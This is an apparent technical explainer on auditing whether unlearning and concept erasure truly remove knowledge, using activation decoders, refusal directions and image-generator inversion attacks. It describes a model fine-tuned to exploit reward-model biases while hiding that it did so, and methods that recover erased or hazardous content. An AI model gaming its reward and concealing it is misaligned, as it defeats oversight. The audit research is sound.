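If v is (1, 0), the state (5, 2) becomes (0, 2). Everything along v disappears and the rest stays the same.

One hypothesis was that the models still contained the answers but refused to give them. Chat models often have a single direction that controls refusal. The researcher found a clean refusal direction in only one of the six models, a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on the biology questions didn't recover. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, so refusal doesn't explain that model's apparent forgetting. In the other five, the test was inconclusive because the direction only partly controlled refusal, the model rarely refused to begin with, or its text was too incoherent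 to judge.

Removing a different direction from the unlearned model gave very different results. To find this direction, the researcher ran forget-set prompts through the original and unlearned models and took the average difference between their hidden states. The table shows the best result for each method, including IDK-AP, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

| Method | Share of the lost accuracy recovered (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
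|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64 | 26.6 | 56.4 |
| ILU-RMU | 61 | 34.3 | 57.9 |
| RMU | 57 | 28.0 | 53.9 |
| IDK-AP | 19 | 34.9 | 42.1 |

The other two models, unlearned with GradDiff and a variant of NPO, showed no confirmed recovery. Random and matched control directions produced no significant gains, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so the effect is specific to this direction.

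The auditor uses the original model to find the direction, but one averaged vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of separate questions, so the answers must come from the unlearned model's weights. It is still unclear how many of the questions a model could answer from ordinary biology alone, and only a model retrained without the hazardous material could show that.

The accuracy figures also overstate how much usable knowledge came back. The NPO model had the largest recovery in the table, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. For RMU and ILU-RMU, the researcher read a small sample of explanations for answers that had changed after the direction was removed. Only 40% of the explanations from RMU and 47% from ILU-RMU supported the correct answer. For answers that had been correct all along, 63% and 60% did, so some of the poor explanations come from damage that unlearning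 had already done to these models.

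## Translating activations into sentences

The logit lens returns single tokens, and patching requires the auditor to know the answer already. Two newer kinds of decoder describe hidden states in whole sentences. An auditor could ask one what illness Anna has, or read its description of what a state seems to contain, without listing the possible answers first. But such a decoder is also a language model, so its output may be something it learned in training, inferred or made up, rather than information in the hidden state.

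### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start each oracle as a copy of the model whose states it will read, the target. The auditor runs a prompt through the target and copies its hidden states from one layer. The oracle then receives the layer number, a placeholder token for each state, and a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?" At each placeholder, an early layer of the oracle combines its own state h with the copied state v:

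h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the oracle adds (0, 5) and continues from (3, 9).

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the passage that produced the states.

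The oracle is trained only on states from the original target, but Karvonen and colleagues test it on fine-tuned copies. In one test, they used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals.

Another test, closer to an unlearning audit, used models fine-tuned on biographies of 100 invented people, which gave facts such as each person's favourite food and country of origin. The prompt contained only "My name is" and the name, and the oracle had never trained on the biographies, so the answer could not come from the prompt or the oracle's own training. On three open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, the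 oracle was right 35% of the time.

The fine-tuned models themselves correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people. The oracles on open models therefore missed most of the facts that an auditor could have got by asking the models directly. An oracle's failure to find Anna's diagnosis is weak evidence that the model has lost it. Wrong answers are also hard to recognise, because the oracle never learned to express uncertainty and often guesses.

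### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a single hidden state h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and has to compute a vector ĥ close to h. Training minimises the average of

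‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a better reconstruction. Both copies first train on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean state)

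A reconstructor that always returned the mean state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well and still contain false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than names, quotations and other details. This is a problem for deletion audits, which usually concern such details.

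They found two signs that a claim is true. True claims recur more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The deletion test is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true. They checked only claims about text the model had just read, so it is unclear how well either sign works for facts stored in the weights.

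### When the decoder supplies the fact

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured how much of such decoders' output comes from the target model. They tested two forerunners of activation oracles, Patchscopes and LIT (latent interpretation tuning). Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a language model with no extra training, and LIT trains the decoder to answer questions about hidden states.

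A common benchmark tests whether a decoder can use a target model's hidden states to answer factual questions, such as what currency is used in a country the target has just read about. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 the original text instead of the hidden states. It averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. They then trained another model to rebuild the text from the hidden states and gave the ordinary copy the rebuilt text, and it again averaged 64%. A decoder can therefore do well on this benchmark by recovering the input and adding its own general knowledge.

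To remove that shortcut, they fine-tuned target models on invented people. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when a person's name hinted at their background. Shuffling the facts so that names were no longer a clue reduced this to 3%. With invented countries, foods and games, both decoders scored zero on everything, although the target models had learned the facts.

Li and colleagues then trained the decoder's own model on the invented facts. The table shows the average accuracy over six attributes.

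| Who had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes (%) | LIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0 | 0 |
| The target and the decoder | 35 | 24 |
| The decoder only | 37 | 27 |

The scores depended almost entirely on whether the decoder, rather than the target, had learned the facts. A decoder trained on the facts had at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so lucky guesses explain some of these scores. An ordinary model could not guess this way because it would not have learned the invented words. An auditor whose decoder was trained on the forget set could appear to find the forgotten facts in any model, including a retrained one.

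Karvonen and colleagues later got a less discouraging result. They also shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue, and their oracles had not learned the facts, but the oracles still did better than the untrained copies. Broader training seems to let a decoder read some stored facts, though not many.

In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was a general question. The audit doesn't show whether this information came from the activations or from the autoencoder's own weights. The autoencoder's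 training text contained none of the documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the audited model, which had already been trained on them.

The name could therefore have come from the hidden state or from the verbaliser's weights. The difference matters a great deal in an unlearning audit, because a verbaliser copied from the original model could supply facts that the provider had removed from the unlearned one. It hardly matters when the verbaliser is a copy of the audited model and the aim is only to find out what information that model contains, since both sources then belong to the same model.

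The way an auditor asks also affects how much the decoder invents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering oracles and found that simply rewording a question changed scores by about ten percentage points. They consider an unprompted description stronger evidence than an answer, because a question gives the decoder material for a plausible guess. For the same reason, "What is in this record?" is a better question than "Does Anna have diabetes?"

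### Knowledge the model does not report

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reveal anything that the target would not report after reading the text. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to guess the age group of a blogger, the period of an old book or the native language of someone who had written an English essay. Qwen saw either the text or only the autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight hidden states from it. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of them.

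This text-only control is better than a single prompt, because one badly worded question could make the descriptions look useful. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The clues were evidently in the text, and the descriptions made Qwen's inferences from them explicit, so the experiment does not show that an autoencoder can retrieve a fact stored only in the weights. The result suggests that an auditor should run the text-only control with the strongest model available, since a weak one may overlook clues in the prompt.

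Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an autoencoder worse for auditing. Reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer. One possible reason is that such information adds little to the reconstruction, so other details displace it. The same may happen to a single patient's diagnosis. An auditor should therefore choose the training checkpoint by how well its descriptions reveal facts the model is known to store, not by its FVE.

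Results also depend on which layer the autoencoder reads. For six secret words, it named the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, which it was trained on. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once did better on these words.

They reduced false claims by adding a short final training phase in which another model rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised claims that it contradicted. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward would not directly help an audit for deleted facts, because the text in such an audit deliberately omits the answer.

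### Describing what changed between two models

An auditor with both the original and the unlearned model can describe the difference between their states. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, do this for fine-tuned models. For a text x, they compute

Δ = h(x; fine-tuned model) − h(x; original model)

and pass Δ to the verbaliser. Subtraction removes whatever the two states have in common, including much of the content of the prompt.

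They applied this to secret-word versions of four open models, with 20 words per model and neutral prompts that never mentioned the words. At the best positions, the descriptions named the secret for most versions. They also counted how often each word appeared in descriptions of models with a different secret. "Book" appeared for nearly all of these models and "song" for many, so seeing either word was poor evidence that it was the secret. An unlearning audit needs the same check, because a decoder that often writes "diabetes" will sometimes be right about Anna by chance.

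Blasi Núñez and colleagues improved the verbaliser by training it further on differences. They rewarded it for naming the secrets of six versions and the answers to word analogies, then tested it on seven versions with other secrets. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the wrong secrets stayed mostly below 2%. On Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

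On a broader task, the autoencoders did worse than older tools. An auditing agent had to work out what kind of harmful advice each of three models had learned to give, and another model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67 with an autoencoder, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a combination of older methods, including Patchscopes and the logit lens. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

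An autoencoder trained on one model does not always work on later versions of that model. FVE mostly stayed about the same or rose for lightly fine-tuned versions of the Qwen and Gemma models. It fell by an average of 0.31 for the secret-word versions of Llama-3.3-70B on prompts related to the secret-word game. The autoencoder was unusable on a Qwen model that had trained on more than five trillion further tokens, mostly code. An auditor should therefore measure FVE on the unlearned model before treating a fact's absence from a description as evidence that the fact was removed.

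The direction of subtraction also matters. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined states as in "king − man + woman", the descriptions often included the added words and almost never the subtracted one. Subtracting the unlearned state from the original should therefore show what unlearning weakened, while the reverse should show what it added, such as a tendency to refuse.

If we subtract the unlearned model's state from the original model's and the sentence decoded from the difference includes Anna's diagnosis, this shows only that unlearning affected the diagnosis. The same is true of a photograph recovered from a weight change. Subtracting the retrained model's state from the unlearned model's is more informative, because a fact that survived unlearning should remain in the difference. For this comparison, both models must come from the same pretrained checkpoint, so that their states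 use roughly the same coordinates.

### A design for unlearning audits

The oracle and autoencoder experiments described here test for knowledge that training added, not knowledge that someone tried to remove. In the closest unlearning audit, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examined individual neurons in public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge.

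In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it has become more urgent to improve and evaluate tools that read activations, and to deploy them as monitors, because models may be doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, advise scepticism about individual factual claims in the descriptions that autoencoders produce, and suggest using autoencoders to form hypotheses that other methods can then test. An unlearning audit can use them to find leads in the same way, but should rely on a result only if it holds up under controls.

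TOFU, with its 200 invented authors, would allow a clean test:

1. Train the decoder on the pretrained model, before that model has learned about any of the authors. Keep all 200 out of the decoder's training data.
2. Prompt the original, unlearned and retrained models with each forgotten author's name, and put the same questions about the resulting states to the decoder.
3. Do the same for retained authors. The decoder does not know them either, so this shows how well it can read stored facts from each model.
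4. Give the decoder the prompt with no states, and then with states from another author's prompt, to measure guessing.
5. Fix the wording of the questions and the number of attempts in advance, and count only specific answers, such as a book title.

Suppose the decoder correctly answers 30% of questions about retained authors from each of the three models' states. For forgotten authors, it scores 30% on the original model, 12% on the unlearned one, and 5% on the retrained one, which is no better than guessing. With enough questions, the seven-point gap between the unlearned and retrained models is evidence that some forgotten facts survive. If the unlearned model's score for retained authors had also fallen to 12%, the drop for forgotten authors would be weak evidence of removal, because unlearning might have damaged both kinds of knowledge equally or just made the states harder to read.

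Hazardous knowledge is harder to test because there is usually no checkpoint from before the model learned it. Using a decoder from another model family doesn't solve this. When Li and colleagues used LIT with Ministral to decode Llama's states, Ministral scored between 0% and 20% on six kinds of fact, compared with 41% to 84% when Llama decoded its own states.

The auditor could instead use a copy of the unlearned model as the decoder. If the decoder's training data omit the hazardous material, any specific knowledge it reveals probably survived unlearning, whether it came from the hidden states or from the copied weights. But training the copy could also revive suppressed knowledge, which makes this partly a relearning test. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for one autoencoder on a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

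## Finding erased concepts inside image generators

An image generator can draw what it has learned, so an auditor can use it as the decoder and avoid the risk that a separately trained decoder supplies the content. However, the input the auditor gives the generator may already contain the picture.

Most of these audits use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released latent diffusion model. Its autoencoder compresses an image into a latent, a 4 × 64 × 64 array of numbers, and can turn it back into an image. Its main network is trained to predict the noise in a noisy latent, given a text prompt. To generate an image, the model starts from random noise, called the latent seed, and removes some of the predicted noise in each of about 50 steps. The prompt influences every step through cross-attention layers, which connect words to parts of the image.

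Developers have tried to erase nudity, artists' styles and celebrities' faces from image generators. Two erasure methods, ESD and UCE, recur in the audits. ESD fine-tunes the network to steer away from what the concept's name would normally produce. UCE uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights so that the name leads to something else. Because both methods rely on the concept's name, an auditor can look for the concept with an input that doesn't contain the name, either an artificial word or a latent seed.

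### Learning a new word for an erased concept

Textual inversion searches for a word vector v that makes the model draw whatever a few example images show. The auditor adds random noise ε to the latents of the examples, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and finds

v* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(z_t, t, v)‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t and ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise. The auditor then uses v* in an ordinary prompt in place of the concept's name.

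Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven erasure methods this way in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. For each of ten kinds of object, they learned a vector from 30 images and used a classifier to check what the models drew after erasure. The models drew the object 9.9% of the time when the prompt named it and 57.9% of the time with the learned vector, compared with 77.9% for the original model. For two film actors, the rate rose from 8% to 67%.

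The example images could have supplied some of what textual inversion recovered. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), which introduced the method, used it to capture styles that the model had no word for. Pham and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In the first, they trained one generator on all ten handwritten digits and another without the digit 0. In the second, they tested textual inversion on four film characters, two of which were rare or absent in a large web collection of the kind used to train Stable Diffusion. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for the missing digit and the rare characters.

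The examples therefore probably don't supply everything. But Pham and colleagues show these results only as pictures, so we can't tell how close a model that had never seen the objects would come to 57.9%. A generator trained without churches would still have seen towers, arched windows and stone walls.

*Opt-In Art* (2024) shows that a generator with such general skills, trained only on photographs, can learn a painter's style from a few examples through a small add-on module. In user studies and automatic tests, it did as well as models trained on huge collections that include art. An add-on can store more information than the single word vector used in textual inversion, so textual inversion would probably recover less from the same generator.

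### Working back to the starting noise

Diffusion inversion looks for the seed that produces a particular image. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, each seed and prompt lead to exactly one image, and the auditor can run the steps in reverse:

z_t = a · z_{t−1} + b · ε̂(z_t, t, c)

Here z_{t−1} is the less noisy latent, c is the prompt, and the noise schedule fixes a and b for each step. The unknown z_t appears on both sides of the equation. The simplest version, DDIM inversion, gives the network z_{t−1} instead, which introduces a small error. Renoise reduces the error by repeatedly putting its latest estimate back into the network. Suppose a is 0.9, b is 0.4, z_{t−1} is 1, and the network always predicts half of its input. Starting from 1, the estimates are 1.1, 1.12 and 1.124, which approach the exact answer, 1.125.

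In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used Renoise to audit nine erasure methods on up to six concepts each. They inverted each image through the erased model over 50 steps, using the image's caption as the prompt, then generated an image from the resulting seed with the same model. They reasoned that if a model had lost a concept, no likely seed should produce a good image of it.

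To measure how likely a seed z is, they use its negative log-likelihood under the random distribution from which the model normally draws seeds:

NLL(z) = (k/2) · log 2π + ½ · Σ zᵢ²

With k = 16,384 numbers in a seed, ordinary random seeds score about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. A lower score is not always better. A seed of all zeros has the lowest possible score, about 15,000, but produces a poor image because the model never trained on such inputs. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measure how far the scores are from those of random seeds:

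relative distance = EMD(erased images, random seeds) / EMD(reference images, random seeds)

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another. The reference images are ordinary photographs without the concept. A relative distance of 1 means the seeds of images showing the erased concept are as typical as those of the reference images, and a high value is supposed to indicate forgetting.

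The mean PSNR was above 25 decibels for every method and concept. The largest relative distance was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, although the appendix gives 2.43. The paper concludes from these results that none of the methods truly erased the concepts. The appendix also includes results for the original model, which change how these numbers should be interpreted.

| Concept | PSNR, erased models | PSNR, original | Relative distance, erased models | Relative distance, original |
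|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.1–34.3 | 34.2 | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Van Gogh | 27.3–27.6 | 27.6 | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |
| Church | 28.7–28.8 | 28.7 | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Garbage truck | 28.9–29.0 | 29.0 | 1.05–1.98 | 1.98 |
| Parachute | 32.3–32.5 | 32.5 | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |

The original model, from which nothing has been erased, already has a relative distance of 2.17 for parachutes, so most of ESD's record score reflects the choice of images. An auditor should compare each erased model's score with the original's score for the same concept, not with 1.

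PSNR hardly differs between models, and for tench it is the same to two decimal places in all of them. The remaining error probably comes from the autoencoder's compression, which these methods don't change. If so, we can learn almost nothing about erasure from PSNR here.

In a second experiment, Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for many seeds for the same image. They started from unrelated photographs, adjusted each one's latent until the autoencoder decoded it as the target image, and inverted the result. This gave at least ten well-separated seeds per image, but the quality was lower, with a mean PSNR below 25 for churches, garbage trucks and Van Gogh. They take the number of seeds as a sign that full erasure may be intractable. However, the variety may come largely from the autoencoder, which can decode many latents into nearly the same picture.

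### Could inversion rebuild any image?

A seed contains as many numbers as the compressed image, so it can encode the whole picture. If a network always predicts zero noise, the reverse step becomes z_t = a · z_{t−1}, so inversion just shrinks the latent and generation enlarges it by the same factors. The image is recovered perfectly even though the network has learned nothing. As with a language model's hidden states, the auditor has recovered their own input.

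The relative distance wouldn't expose this network. All its seeds would be close to zero and score about 15,000, whether or not the image showed a church, so the ratio of the two distances would be about 1. Only the separate distances would reveal the problem.

Rusanovsky and colleagues respond to the objection that inversion is too powerful with a test on a scrambled image. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result through a model that was supposed to have forgotten churches. The seed scored 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church, and the PSNR was only 15. The scrambled picture's seed was about seven standard deviations from the average random seed, while the intact church's was between two and three. Likelihood can therefore distinguish a natural image from a scrambled one. But a photograph of something the model has never seen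 is also a natural image, so the test doesn't show that the model remembers churches.

Their other reply is that, by their definition, a model remembers a concept if it can generate it with reasonable likelihood, whether this ability comes from training images or from generalisation. This definition makes sense if the aim is to prevent anyone from producing nude images. But it doesn't help establish whether an artist's paintings still influence the model, because a generator that had never trained on them might also meet the definition.

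The missing control is again a model retrained on everything except the concept. Retraining Stable Diffusion is expensive, but the photograph-only generator in *Opt-In Art* could serve as a control for paintings. An auditor could also invert images of something newer than the model's training data, such as a new film character.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, ran a weaker version of this control, using a network with random weights. Plain inversion still returned recognisable pictures of Taylor Swift. The latents on the way to the seed had far too little energy, meaning the sum of their squared values, much like the shrinking latents in the zero-noise example. For a real diffusion process, the expected energy at step t is

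ᾱ_t · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · D

where z₀ is the image's latent, D is the number of values in it, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. TINA+ searches for a seed without any text prompt and penalises latents whose energy is more than ten standard deviations too low. With this penalty, the random network no longer produced a recognisable Taylor Swift in the three examples shown.

TINA+ made image generators produce concepts that had been erased from them. Averaged over eight erasure methods, it recovered nudity in 91.7% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the best of five text-based attacks. The gap was widest for STEREO, an erasure method designed to resist text-based attacks. None of the five text-based attacks recovered any of three celebrities erased with STEREO, while TINA+ recovered them in 46% to 94% of cases.

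These results are better evidence than plain inversion because they rule out the crudest kind of false reconstruction. But the energy check shows only that a path looks like ordinary diffusion, which doesn't establish that the model contains information about the person in the resulting image. A generator trained on millions of other faces might have an equally plausible path to Taylor Swift's. The target images also came from the original Stable Diffusion model, so the tests covered only images it could already produce.

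### White-box and black-box tests

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of inversion under two levels of access. In the white-box tests, the auditor has the erased model's weights and inverts through that model. In the black-box tests, the auditor inverts through the original model and gives the resulting word or seed to the erased one. The benchmark covers ten everyday classes, such as cats and trucks, and three erasure methods: ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against attacks. The table shows how often, in per cent, an object detector found the erased concept.

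| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Learned word, white-box | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned word, black-box | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Inverted seed, no prompt, white-box | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Inverted seed, no prompt, black-box | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted seed, prompt naming the concept, black-box | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

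Inverted seeds without a prompt give the highest rates, but these seeds can also encode a whole picture. In the black-box version, the original model helped produce the seed, so even a high rate doesn't show how much the erased model contributed. UCE's rate of 95.2% is probably high because UCE edits how the model responds to words, and without a prompt the edit has little to act on. When the prompt names the concept, UCE's rate falls to 34.7% with seeds from the same original model.

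Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which finds the region of the latent that corresponds to the concept and replaces that region with noise during generation. For ESD, IRECE lowers the white-box rate without a prompt from 92.9% to 35.1%. It doesn't change any weights, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model has lost any knowledge.

### Blocked guidance or destroyed knowledge

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) proposes two accounts of what erasure does. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model could still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept by any method, and a prompt for it produces the nearest thing the model can still generate.

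To tell these apart, they combined textual inversion with tests that use other inputs:

- In inpainting, the erased model fills in the missing part of a picture of the concept.
- In diffusion completion, the original model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model does the rest.
- In noise-based probing, the auditor prompts for the concept, adds extra noise after every denoising step, and keeps the best of several attempts.

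The table shows what percentage of the time a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over objects and art styles. The last column gives the accuracy on unrelated concepts. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the other layers. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly erasing inputs that bring the concept back. The task vector method trains a model to draw the concept more often and then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

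| Method | Concept named | Textual inversion | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
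| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear successful when the prompt names the concept. Under textual inversion and completion after five steps, the first four behave like avoidance, while the last three behave more like destruction. The last three also do the most damage to unrelated concepts, so some of their low scores may reflect a generator that is worse overall.

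Inpainting scores differ little between the methods, ranging from 61.7% to 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the original model. The classifier judges the whole picture, including the part the auditor supplied. Completion has a similar problem, which grows with the number of steps the original model runs. STEREO's score rises from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten, perhaps because the outline of the object is already there.

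Lu and colleagues also gradually increased the strength of erasure and looked at what the model generated in place of the erased concept. Gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to produce one consistent replacement, as the destruction account predicts, while the two ESD versions produced more varied images. They caution that the division is not absolute, since some methods pass one test and fail another.

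STEREO is the hardest case to interpret. Concepts erased with it appear destroyed when tested with textual inversion, yet Xiang and colleagues recovered churches in 78% of cases and tench in 66%. STEREO may block every route through text and leave the visual knowledge intact, as they argue, or the inverted seed may have supplied enough of the picture for any competent generator to finish it. We can't tell which without testing a generator that never trained on churches.

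### Tests that supply less of the picture

Noise-based probing avoids this ambiguity because the auditor supplies no image of the concept. Ordinary noise is sometimes enough to bring the concept back. Lu and colleagues report that a deterministic sampler produced the erased concepts close to 0% of the time, while standard samplers that add random noise produced them in 13% to 21% of cases for ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) finds that a prompt that seems safe with one random seed may bring back the erased concept with another. Auditors should therefore try many ordinary seeds before they invert anything, because if the concept appears, that is good evidence that the model can still generate it.

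Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, give the erased model only a general direction for the concept. They run pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", through the original model and use a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to the difference. They select a few dozen features whose response weakened after erasure and add the original model's values for them to the erased model's activations. They use the same addition for every test prompt, so it can't contain a particular picture.

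Cats returned in 62% to 81% of images for five of the six erasure methods and in 10% for the sixth. When the researchers assigned the same values to random features, the rate was at most 6%. Nudity also returned often, but Monet's style never did, and Pikachu appeared in at most a quarter of images. These figures somewhat overstate the recovery, because they come from the better of two ways of choosing layers for each case and because the detector counted some images that showed only textures or parts of the concept.

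The results with random features make it unlikely that just any disturbance of the same size would produce a cat. They don't show that all the information came from the erased model, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have built the cat from what the direction supplied. A few dozen numbers per layer seem too few to encode how to draw a cat in a new scene, so the erased model probably kept much of that ability. The failures with Monet and Pikachu are harder to interpret, because a different direction or a larger amount of the same one might have worked.

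## Setting the pass mark with retrained models and controls

To judge whether a reconstruction score counts as a failure, an auditor needs reference scores from the same test after a successful removal. For instance, we could not tell how much information about cats remained in an image generator after erasure, because nobody had run the test on a generator trained without cat images. The auditor should choose the decoder, layers, scoring metric and pass mark before testing the unlearned model.

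### Five controls

- The original model: nobody has removed anything from it, so if the decoder fails here, a low score for the unlearned model means nothing.
- Several retrained models: each follows the original's training recipe without the forget set, from a different random seed. Their average is the score to expect after a successful removal, and their spread shows how far a score can move by chance.
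- Unseen inputs: these resemble the forget set, but no model has trained on them. They show how well each model preserves inputs of this kind in general.
- An untrained network: this has the same architecture with random weights. Anything the decoder recovers from it comes from the input, the architecture or the decoder.
- A decoder that receives no activation: its output shows what it can produce from its own training. A decoder that learned with activations may behave oddly when it gets only zeros, so it is fairer to train a second one without them from the start.

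The right unseen inputs depend on what the provider claims to have removed. For a single photograph, the auditor needs other photographs of similar subjects from the same source. For the whole class "bird", the auditor needs images of a class that none of the models trained on. With unseen bird photographs, the auditor would miss a failed removal. A model that can still represent birds will preserve forgotten and unseen birds equally well, so the gap between them will be zero.

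The forgotten and unseen letters also have to match in superficial features. If the forgotten ones date from 2019 and the unseen ones from 2026, the scores may differ because of the dates. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) points to this problem in membership inference for language models, where a mismatch between two sets of texts can look like memorisation.

### A worked verdict

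The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has removed 200 photographs from an image classifier. The auditor rebuilds them from one layer and scores the results by SSIM.

| Model | Forgotten images | Unseen images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Unlearned | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Retrained (average) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Untrained network | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
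| Decoder without activations | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The decoder works on the original model, so the test could have detected a failure. The unlearned model's excess over the retrained models is

(0.60 − 0.42) − (0.44 − 0.43) = 0.18 − 0.01 = 0.17

Subtracting the scores on unseen images removes any general difference between the models. If the unlearned model had scored 0.58 on unseen images, it would be better at preserving photographs in general, and the excess would be only 0.01. Comparing 0.60 with 0.44 directly would miss this.

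The gap also varies among the retrained models, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The excess is almost six times as large, but that ratio means little unless the auditor has enough retrained models to estimate the spread. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, one more retrained model should land within

t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

of the average 95% of the time. Here n is the number of retrained models, s is the standard deviation of their gaps, and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For s = 0.03, the limit is 0.47 with two retrained models, 0.15 with three, 0.09 with five and 0.07 with ten. An excess of 0.17 is therefore weak evidence with two retrained models and strong evidence with ten.

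A rank test does not assume a normal distribution. If removal were perfect, the unlearned model would be equally likely to fall at any position in a ranking with the retrained models. With ten retrained models, it would rank above all ten by chance one time in eleven. Reducing that chance to 5% requires 19 retrained models.

The original model's excess is 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30, so the unlearned model keeps 57% of it. That percentage doesn't measure the share of information that survived, because SSIM doesn't rise in proportion to what a viewer can learn from a picture.

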